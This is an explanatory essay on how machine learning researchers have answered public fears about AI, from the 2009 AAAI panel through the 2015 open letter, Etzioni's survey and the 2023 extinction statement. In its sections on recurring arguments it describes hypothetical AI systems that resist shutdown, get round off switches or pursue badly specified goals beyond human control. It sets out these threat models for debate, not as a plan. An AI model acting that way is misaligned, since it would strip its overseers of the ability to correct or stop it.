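# How machine learning researchers have received public concern about AI, and how they should respond to it

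## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators, face recognition and the agents that now write software all use it, and in ordinary speech "AI" usually means machine learning. Since about 2009, people outside the field, and some inside it, have voiced fears about its consequences, from lost jobs to human extinction. Some of the researchers who build these systems have ridiculed the fears, corrected them or kept silent. Others have argued back, signed joint statements or resigned.

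Those answers have also become a subject of dispute. Part of the dispute is about what researchers said, why they said it, and how it affected public trust and policy. Part of it is about conduct, including whether a researcher who thinks a fear is mistaken owes the public an explanation. Participants tend to argue both parts at once, using words such as "dismissive" and "alarmist" that already imply a judgment.

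### The machine learning community

The machine learning community means the people who do and publish AI research, in universities and in companies. Its boundaries are unclear. For their survey of AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive. These included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who only apply it. People also disagree about who counts as an expert. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that AI endangers humanity, surveys objections to that view in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He argues that being skilled at building AI does not make someone skilled at judging its safety, much as an expert on cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. He also records the opposite complaint, that many people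 who work on AI safety do not write code.

Universities and companies reward different things. An academic's career depends on papers, grants and the good opinion of other academics. Tenure protects the speech of those who have it, but academics still face pressure. One objection on Yampolskiy's list is that public talk of danger could cost the field its funding and bring on another "AI winter", a period when research money becomes scarce.

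Staff at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, have more to lose. Part of their pay often comes as shares in the company. Quartz reported in 2024 that OpenAI employees who refused to sign its confidentiality agreements forfeited their equity. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by current and former lab employees, objected that such agreements kept its signatories from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies at fault. OpenAI has since dropped a clause against disparaging the company and released former employees from it, according to a spokesperson cited in Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies for more whistleblower protections*. Staff also hold back for reasons other than contracts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, avoided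 criticising any company while Google employed him, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues were now afraid to speak in ways that had been normal the week before.

Lab employees also know things that academics do not, because they work with models before release. So the researchers who know the newest systems best are often the least free to describe them. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this problem to grow as companies, which have reasons for secrecy, take over more of the research.

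The dispute also involves two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is known for work on loss of control and catastrophe, while AI ethics is known for work on present harms such as bias and surveillance. They compete for attention and funding, and members of each have accused the other of focusing on the wrong problems.

### What people fear

Public concern means worry about AI among people who do not build it. It covers at least six fears, and a researcher can share one while rejecting another.

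The fear about jobs is that AI will replace paid work faster than new work appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that economists disagree about this. Misuse means people using AI to cause harm, for example to commit fraud or blackmail, make fake intimate images, launch cyberattacks or perhaps help build a biological weapon. Unfairness arises when a system learns from biased records and repeats the bias in decisions such as whom to hire or whom the police should watch. The worry about concentrated power is that a few companies will control the computing power, data and software that everyone else comes to depend on.

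The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Extinction is a separate fear, although people often confuse the two. Humans might lose control of AI and survive. They might also die out through misuse while every AI system did exactly as its user asked, for instance if someone released a virus designed with AI's help.

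Even official lists of risks omit some public concerns. The 2026 edition of the international report leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, because it focuses more narrowly on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capability. It therefore does not cover biased hiring programs, for example.

In the AI debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classed risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved "existential" for those that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He counts a world war with conventional weapons as an "endurable" risk because humanity could recover from it, though it would be horrible.

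The definition leaves open how likely such an outcome is. Bostrom also measures risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. He counts this as a real existential risk then, although physics later showed it to be impossible. On that view, a researcher who says "this will never happen" and a member of the public who says "this is a risk" may not contradict each other if the researcher cannot yet show why it will never happen.

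### Dismissal, disagreement and engagement

Dismissal means setting a concern aside without answering the reasons for it, for instance by ridiculing it or questioning the motives of those who hold it. Disagreement means rejecting the concern and giving reasons. Engagement means publicly answering the reasons for the concern while being open to changing one's view or conduct, and it does not require agreement. To test these definitions, consider three short replies to someone who fears that a future AI system, pursuing a badly specified goal, will resist its makers' attempts to switch it off.

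The reply "That is science fiction" is a dismissal because it assigns the worry to a genre without addressing the reasoning behind it. The worried person cannot tell from it whether the mistake is in supposing that AI systems pursue goals, that they would resist, or that nobody could stop them. The speaker may have a good argument that they haven't given, and anyone who hears it should then reassess the reply.

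The value of a reply that begins "I think it unlikely because..." depends on the reason it gives. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, once argued that evolution gave humans their drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. Yampolskiy answers that the drives can appear without anyone building them in, since almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on. The two men flatly disagree, but each has made a claim the other can challenge. Whether LeCun's reply also counts as engagement depends on whether he would drop it if his claim failed, which the argument alone does not show.

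"Here is what would change my mind" supplies that missing part. A researcher might name a test, such as a model that disables its own off switch in an experiment where nobody told it to. This commits the researcher in advance, but the commitment is empty if the only evidence they would accept is the catastrophe itself, or if they name a harder test each time a system meets the last one. The British government's Sciencewise programme, which organises public discussion of science, likewise requires those who start a dialogue to be "potentially willing and able to change their minds" (*The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, 2018 edition). "Able" matters in a company, where an employee may be persuaded but have no power to alter the product.

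A researcher who dismisses a concern may still be right about it, since some fears are groundless. Nobody has to repeat a rebuttal every time a concern comes up; pointing to an existing answer counts as answering it. People who warn about AI can be dismissive too. Yampolskiy calls some opponents "deniers" and attributes part of their doubt to salaries and stock options. That would be dismissal if he stopped there, but he goes on to answer their arguments, many of them in a line or two.

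Researchers' silence is harder to classify, because it may come from contractual restrictions, a busy schedule or contempt, and outsiders can't tell which. Perceived incredulity is the public's impression that experts find its worries not worth believing or answering, whatever the experts actually think.

### Five things a rejection can mean

A researcher who dismisses a fear about AI may mean that it is false, that it is premature, that it distracts from nearer harms, that it is marketing, or that dealing with it is someone else's job. Each claim needs different evidence, and people arguing about AI often give good answers to claims the other side did not make.

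Calling a concern false means claiming that the harm cannot happen or is extremely improbable. Yampolskiy's catalogue includes many versions of this claim, such as that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is impossible, that a machine without a body can do no damage, or that people can always switch the machine off. The relevant evidence concerns mechanisms and comes from theory, modelling and laboratory tests of how systems behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that little other evidence exists for dangers that depend on future capabilities. The number of experts who doubt the danger is weaker evidence, though it carries some weight where outsiders cannot follow the technical argument.

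People who call concern about AI "premature" grant that the danger may be real but think it is too far off to deserve effort now. Whether they are right depends both on how soon the danger might arrive, which forecasts of AI progress can help estimate, and on how long safeguards would take to develop. If a dangerous system is thirty years away and a reliable method of control needs forty, work should have started already. But rules written too early may fit the technology badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

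The claim that talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms is about attention and money, so it can be true even if the danger of extinction is real. O'Donovan and colleagues take roughly this position when they urge policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already worry the public rather than speculate about future ones. Supporting the claim requires evidence that funds, newspaper space or legislative time spent on extinction would otherwise have gone to bias or surveillance. It also requires comparing the harms, since moving effort from a small problem to a large one is no loss.

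The charge of marketing is that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerously powerful, or that they invite regulation which only large firms can afford to obey. The relevant evidence is about motive and benefit, and includes internal documents, lobbying records, and whether the same warning comes from people who have nothing to sell or who lose money by giving it. This evidence can show that a speaker is unreliable, but not that the warning is false, because a company may profit from a real danger. The motives behind reassurance can be suspect too, and Yampolskiy compares AI companies that play down risk to tobacco firms that vouched for cigarettes.

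Finally, a researcher may accept the concern entirely but hold that regulators, users or a separate safety team are responsible for dealing with it. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for research and society answers for its uses. Part of the claim can be tested by checking whether the regulator exists, has the staff and legal powers it would need, and could act before the harm occurs. Whether a person who builds a tool shares the blame for its use is a moral question.

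### Terms from the study of science and the public

Scientists argued with the public over nuclear power, mad cow disease and genetically modified crops long before they did over AI. Researchers who studied those disputes developed terms for describing them.

The deficit model is the assumption that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and that teaching them will restore trust. Wilsdon and Willis (2004), in *See-through Science*, trace its influence in Britain to a 1985 report for the Royal Society, the national academy of science, which made promoting public understanding part of every scientist's duty. Social researchers now widely regard the assumption as flawed, but it appears on both sides of the AI debate. Yampolskiy applies it to sceptical fellow researchers instead of the public. He concludes that education is the only remedy for their scepticism, and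 that an intelligent person could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

Public dialogue is organised discussion between lay people and experts that is meant to influence decisions. The Sciencewise programme excludes one-way communication and exercises meant to win support for a policy that officials have already chosen. Ministers still make the decisions. In *Sciencewise*, Weeks (2026), who directs the programme, gives the example of a 2012 dialogue on an IVF technique that uses genetic material from three people to prevent inherited disease. The technique became legal in Britain three years later, and Weeks credits the dialogue with making the technique more acceptable.

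Upstream involvement means consulting the public while researchers and funders are still setting their aims. Downstream involvement comes only once a product is in use. Wilsdon and Willis argue that downstream discussion is limited to whether the product is safe, while upstream, people can still usefully ask who needs the technology, who will control it and who will benefit, and the answers can alter what researchers build. For a chatbot, consultation about warning labels after release would be downstream, and consultation about whether to build a system that imitates friendship would be upstream.

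Boundary-work is how scientists protect their standing by marking off real science from what they regard as outside it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), who introduced the term, identified what scientists gain by it in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*: authority and careers for themselves, the denial of both to "pseudoscientists", and freedom from political interference. His examples include the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who contrasted science with religion before one audience and with practical engineering before another, and the dispute in nineteenth-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull. The scientists who shut phrenology out were right about it, so boundary-work can serve scientists' interests and still be correct. Describing the phrase "science fiction" as boundary-work therefore explains what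 a researcher may gain by using it, but doesn't settle whether the fear in question deserves the label.

### Dates and kinds of evidence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society in the United States, reviews fears that humans could lose control of AI and declares itself sceptical, in a passage that Yampolskiy reprints. |
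| January 2015 | AI researchers and others sign an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. |
| May 2023 | Heads of frontier labs and leading academics sign a 22-word statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Fortune reports. |
| June 2024 | Current and former lab employees publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. |
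| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. |
| October 2026 | OpenAI fires three safety researchers. |

OpenAI cites a "breach of trust" for firing three safety researchers, while the researchers accuse the company of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

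Letters, speeches and resignations of this sort show what a person was willing to say in public at the time. They reveal little about the colleagues who said nothing, and a signature shows that the signer agreed with a text but not why.

Surveys reach the quieter majority of researchers, but only those who reply. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that people who choose to answer a questionnaire about AI are unlikely to be typical, and their own questionnaire was available only in English. Wording also matters, because asking for the probability of extinction measures something different from asking an open question about what worries a person most. If few respondents mention extinction in answer to the open question, the others may still think it possible. Interviews record people's reasons in their own words, but include too few people to show how common each reason is.

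Opinion polls can measure whether the public trusts AI researchers, but polls alone cannot show whether anything researchers said caused that trust or distrust. Experiments can give better evidence of cause, because an experimenter who shows randomly chosen groups different replies to the same worry can attribute a difference in their trust to the replies. However, an effect measured minutes after people read a reply may not last. Policy cases involve decisions with real consequences, and documents may show that officials relied on what experts told them, but nobody can test whether different advice would have changed the decision.

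## How prominent researchers answered the first wave of concern, 2009 to 2022

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its brief, available on AAAI's website, included "a review and response" to concerns that humans could lose control of intelligent computers. The panel's 25 researchers included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became prominent sceptics in the press a few years later. Horvitz told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that the field would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later because so many people were talking about the rise of intelligent machines.

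The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, chaired the panel with Horvitz. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) gave its interim findings. The members were equally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of a large-scale loss of control. The chairs also played down the parallel with 1975. They wrote that the biologists had faced a sudden and urgent development, whereas AI researchers often found their own field's progress disappointing.

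Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, traced public fears mainly to popular culture, including novels and films about runaway robots. They wrote that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes". The panel suggested telling people about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and educating them about AI's promise, which is close to the deficit model. It also wanted scientists to explain why they were comfortable themselves, but the chairs published almost none of those reasons.

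The members took other dangers seriously. They asked for research on verifying how complex systems will behave. They also foresaw malicious software that would learn about its victims over long periods and then act in secret, and wanted defences in place before any criminal tried it. Not every member shared the scepticism about loss of control. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on that subject, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves. He called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario", a remark the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015).

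Horvitz told The New York Times that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, a Christian belief about the end of the world. That remark concerns why people believe in superintelligence and doesn't address their arguments. But he also told an American radio interviewer that even a small chance of such scenarios justified "investing time and effort to be proactive". He later launched a century-long study of AI's effects at Stanford, which he described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) as an outgrowth of the panel.

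According to the newspaper's headline, the scientists worried that machines might outsmart people, and a caption under a photograph of a robot read "Servant now, master later?" Further down, the reporter noted that the participants generally discounted superintelligence. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised scientists to engage the public early. He said the two sides in the dispute over genetically modified food had become entrenched and "people talk right past each other".

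About five years later, in his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had found warnings from outside the field "too alarmist", but wrote that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had since changed their view. The main cause was that machines had begun to see and hear, after more than fifty years of attempts. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, had made this possible, though many researchers had given up on them before they started to work well. The panel had been calm partly because progress was slow, and that reason no longer held.

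### Warnings and replies in 2014 and 2015

The warnings that reached a mass audience came from people more famous than any AI researcher. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" might be humanity's worst mistake, according to a University of Nottingham blog. One co-author was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, so the warnings did not come only from outsiders.

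That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that an AI far more capable than its makers could pursue its goals with disastrous results, and that work to prevent this should begin well in advance. The entrepreneur Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", as quoted in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*. In December Hawking told the BBC that AI could "spell the end of the human race".

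Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, had already answered in November with Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), in which he wrote, "I say, relax. Chill." In a passage that the blogger Eugene Wei quoted in *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (2014), Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were mistaking progress on narrow skills, such as recognising a cat in a picture, for progress on the far harder task of building a machine with feelings and a will of its own.

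Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. He told a reporter in February 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might become pressing in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on them productively yet. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* contains the whole interview, including the technical argument that later quotations usually left out. Ng pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human learning works differently and that human-level AI would need significantly new ideas.

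Ng therefore disagreed with the fear and gave reasons, although people repeated his joke without them. His argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that dangerous AI is very far away, though Ng admitted he did not know whether it would take hundreds of years or thousands. The second is that people will see the problem coming and have time to deal with it. A colony on Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, but people who fear an intelligence explosion expect the decisive stage to be fast.

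Ng did worry publicly that AI would displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. By 2017 he was arguing that hype about evil AI distracted from this problem, telling the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that it was being used to "whitewash" the loss of jobs.

Facebook's LeCun said in an interview that some possibilities were so remote that "we can write science fiction about it". When asked to clarify, he said in an answer Alexander reprinted that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, people still needed to think about it, design precautions and set up ethics panels, as biologists had done before genetic engineering became common. LeCun also had a professional reason to want calmer talk. He had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", since funders who expect too much withdraw their money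 when disappointed.

### The open letter of January 2015

While this argument ran in the press, about seventy researchers met privately in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015 to discuss AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, hosted the meeting and invited no reporters so that people could speak candidly. The institute published an open letter on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). CSER is a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and its founders were among the first signatories.

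The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. Its signatories wanted research on how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and on making systems do what people want them to do. They did not mention extinction or ask for a ban or pause. An accompanying document on research topics had sections on superintelligence, law, economics and computer security. The letter's broad wording attracted people who disagreed about much else. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom signed, as did LeCun, Etzioni, Horvitz and Selman. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, also signed.

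Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria that journalists were spreading and to draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). He said of an AI takeover that "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should study it, much as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

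Much of the press reported an emergency instead. CNET's headline was *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015). Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) carried a picture of the Terminator. BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the signatories had made no such pledge. The BBC's article was more accurate and quoted the letter fairly, but it also repeated Hawking's warning from a month earlier about the end of the human race, which was not in the letter.

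The alarmed reading of the letter had some basis, however. The institute existed to reduce risks that could wipe out humanity, and within days Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, explaining that civilisation might not recover from some outcomes. Popular Science then added a note admitting that its reporter had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Selman could explain why he had signed, but the letter was mild enough that others could sign for different reasons, so the list of names alone did not show whether the field was calming people down or warning them.

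### Competing lists of experts

Journalists also began to speak for researchers as a group. One article was headlined *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted several AI researchers. One of them, Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that dystopian visions confuse intelligence with autonomy.

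Alexander replied in May 2015 with his own list of eminent AI and machine learning researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about its imminent arrival. He found ten living researchers, including Russell, McAllester, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on learning by trial and error. He added Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two founders of computing who had foreseen machines overtaking people. Turing had written that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

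Alexander's list refuted the claim that no real expert was concerned. It was not evidence of how many were, because he had searched for concerned researchers, just as Naam had searched for sceptics. Not everyone on the list feared AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed them as its heirs.

Alexander did not think the two camps were far apart. He thought both believed that human-level AI was distant, that a few bright people should start working on the problem, and that nobody should ban AI research. In his view they disagreed about when to start preparing, which depended on whether AI would improve slowly enough for people to respond. He may have understated the dispute, since a sceptic who would spare "a few people" to study a curiosity is far from a believer who thinks humanity's survival depends on those people. But his reading explains how LeCun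 and Bostrom could sign the same letter.

### One survey and two headlines

In March 2016 Etzioni sought data on researchers' views instead of relying on quotations. At his request, AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its fellows, who are usually chosen for a decade or more of important contributions to the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, followed by a single question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

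| Answer | Share of replies | Number | Etzioni's grouping | Dafoe and Russell's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | Foreseeable | Will happen |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | Foreseeable | Will happen |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | Beyond the foreseeable horizon | Will happen |
| Never | 25% | 20 | Beyond the foreseeable horizon | Will not happen |

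Etzioni added up the bottom two rows and found that 92.5% of the fellows put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. He concluded that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review published his article that September under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They added the top three rows and got the rival headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The two headlines differ only in how they count the 54 people who answered "more than 25 years". That answer covered someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 as well as the fellow who commented "Centuries most likely. But not never." Russell had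 given the same answer, and Etzioni counted him among the people who saw no threat.

Neither headline follows from the question. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so a fellow who thought it would kill everyone in 2050 would have counted as unworried. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because people may name a date for something without being certain it will happen. The survey also got no reply from 113 of the fellows.

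Dafoe and Russell pointed out that in Bostrom's own survey of the most-cited AI researchers, more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed a research institute on AI risk, had given the average estimate for catastrophe alone as 8% in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*.

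Etzioni's argument also failed to show that a distant danger is no threat. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should ignore climate change too because its worst effects were more than 25 years off. Etzioni had also complained that prophets of doom overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell replied that an engineer who studies how a nuclear reactor might melt down has not forgotten that it makes electricity.

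Etzioni had also printed anonymous comments from the fellows. One fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "'Donald Trump' of AI", according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. The comment was plainly dismissive, and its author, being anonymous, did not have to defend it. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni wrote that he should not have quoted it, and that he had apologised to Bostrom by email and Bostrom had accepted. He stood by his data, and said that "time will tell" on the rest.

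Etzioni was closer to his critics than the headlines implied. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years. Later he proposed warning signs, or "canaries", that would show human-level AI approaching, and so stated in advance what would change his mind. In the online discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader objected that if human-level AI might follow soon after the canaries collapse, people should start worrying well before then.

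### The recurring arguments

By 2021 the objections were familiar enough that Yampolskiy could sort thirty-five of them into six groups, with a short rebuttal to each. He is firmly on the side of the concerned, and he sometimes states the sceptics' case weakly or answers it badly. For example, he replies to people who think superintelligence is almost impossible that even a tiny probability matters when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. That reasoning would justify unlimited spending to prevent any imaginable disaster. His replies to the three most common objections are better.

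Ng, Brooks and Etzioni all made versions of the argument that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. Yampolskiy answers that it might come early, and that safeguards may take longer to develop than the AI. Muehlhauser had argued in 2014 that safeguards would need several decades of work, even though he expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did.

Dafoe and Russell used a story from physics to illustrate that advanced AI could arrive early. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that a confident expert can be wrong about what is possible, but it is a single case, chosen because he was wrong. The AI pioneer John McCarthy was more cautious and, according to McAllester,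 used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years.

People used the phrase "just a tool" to make two different claims. Daniela Rus, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, used it in her *Remarks on AI* (2017) to mean that AI is neither good nor bad in itself. She also said that her job included listening to people's fears and asking them questions. Her claim that AI is neutral is relevant to misuse, but someone who fears losing control of AI doubts that it will remain a tool. The second claim is that engineers can build systems that only advise and never act. Yampolskiy replies that the line between a tool and an agent is blurred and shifts as programs gain abilities. A program that suggests a route is a tool, but it becomes harder to classify once it also drives the car and rearranges the passenger's appointments.

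**"Switch it off."** Yampolskiy answers this by pointing to computer viruses, which are far simpler than any feared AI and which nobody can simply turn off. The comparison is only partly fair, because a virus survives by copying itself onto thousands of ordinary machines, while a very large AI system may need specialised hardware that its owner can unplug. Russell's argument that AI systems would try to stay switched on, which Muehlhauser quoted, is the stronger reply, because an off switch works only if the system does not get round it first. Horvitz and other AI scientists had already considered how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself.

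Many sceptics also assumed that a dangerous AI would have to be conscious or malicious. Ng said that he saw no path to software that would "turn evil", and that few people he talked to thought the field was heading towards sentience. Dafoe and Russell answered that the danger comes from giving a powerful system a badly specified objective, and from the possibility that nobody could reverse the result, neither of which requires consciousness or malice.

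Some of the sceptics' premises are now out of date. In 2015 Selman doubted that computers would become "great programmers, or great mathematicians", and suspected that the barriers might be fundamental. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding tasks. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of computation.

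METR also found that public models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. Systems that can do that much work alone are hard to describe as mere advisers. Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, but companies have built both into the same products because customers want work done for them.

Other premises still hold or remain unsettled. None of the fellows Etzioni surveyed expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. Whether AI can be conscious is as disputed as before. A system's skill at programming does not show that it would resist its owners, so the argument about off switches needs different evidence.

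### What famous quotations cannot show

Quotations from eminent researchers show that some experts hold a view, but little about how common it is. Prominent researchers have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at anything from 99% (Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (LeCun), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). A journalist could quote either man accurately and still mislead readers about the researchers whose estimates fall between theirs. The reporter for Popular Science wrote that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were in "the extreme minority", but cited no count. Alexander later remarked that a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts had found a few dozen experts who were certain of human-level AI before 2050, though people had often told him that no serious researcher held that view.

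A single quotation may not represent a researcher's views. LeCun, Horvitz and Etzioni each made some statements that supported one side and some that supported the other. In January 2016, MIT Technology Review introduced an interview with Bengio, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, by saying that people who worried about dangerous machines misunderstood computer science. In an online discussion of Bengio's views that year, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a doctoral student in his laboratory wrote that Bengio had "moved on this issue".

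Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed the debate from 2014 to 2018 and found that famous people from other fields had shaped both press coverage and government policy papers, while AI experts were largely absent. The few researchers whom reporters did call tended to run large laboratories, some of which belonged to companies that sold AI. Thousands of other researchers published papers and taught students but were not asked for their views.

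The conflicting quotations could themselves alarm people outside the field. An economist writing for Econlib compared them to the long lists of economists on each side of the minimum wage debate, which in his experience meant that nobody knew the answer. He wrote that if the same was true of AI, he was "very worried", and would stay worried until the sceptics had persuaded Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom.

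## Statements, signatures and resignations since 2023

### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio, who had signed the mild open letter of 2015, later wrote that the chatbot showed him the field had advanced much further than he and many others had assumed. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that for years he had "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find the fix in time. He now calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that he believed what let him keep doing work he loved.

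In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2015 letter, published another in which Bengio and the other signatories asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, and companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into more advanced models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*.

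Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Many of the field's best-known figures signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories of the 2015 open letter had written only of "potential pitfalls". The 2023 statement referred to extinction but gave no probability, date or account of how it would happen.

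### Two replies from inside the field

Ng answered about a week later. "I struggle to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction," he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), an open letter to readers of his newsletter. He accepted that AI brings bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentrated power, but he thought that better health, better education and cheaper goods far outweighed these harms.

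In his 2015 remark about Mars, Ng had said that the danger was too distant to work on. Now he said that he could not see what the danger was, but that because he respected some of the signatories he had "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He promised to talk to people who believed in the risk, asked readers to suggest names, and said he would report what he learned. This counts as engagement by the definitions used here, although Ng rejected the fear almost completely.

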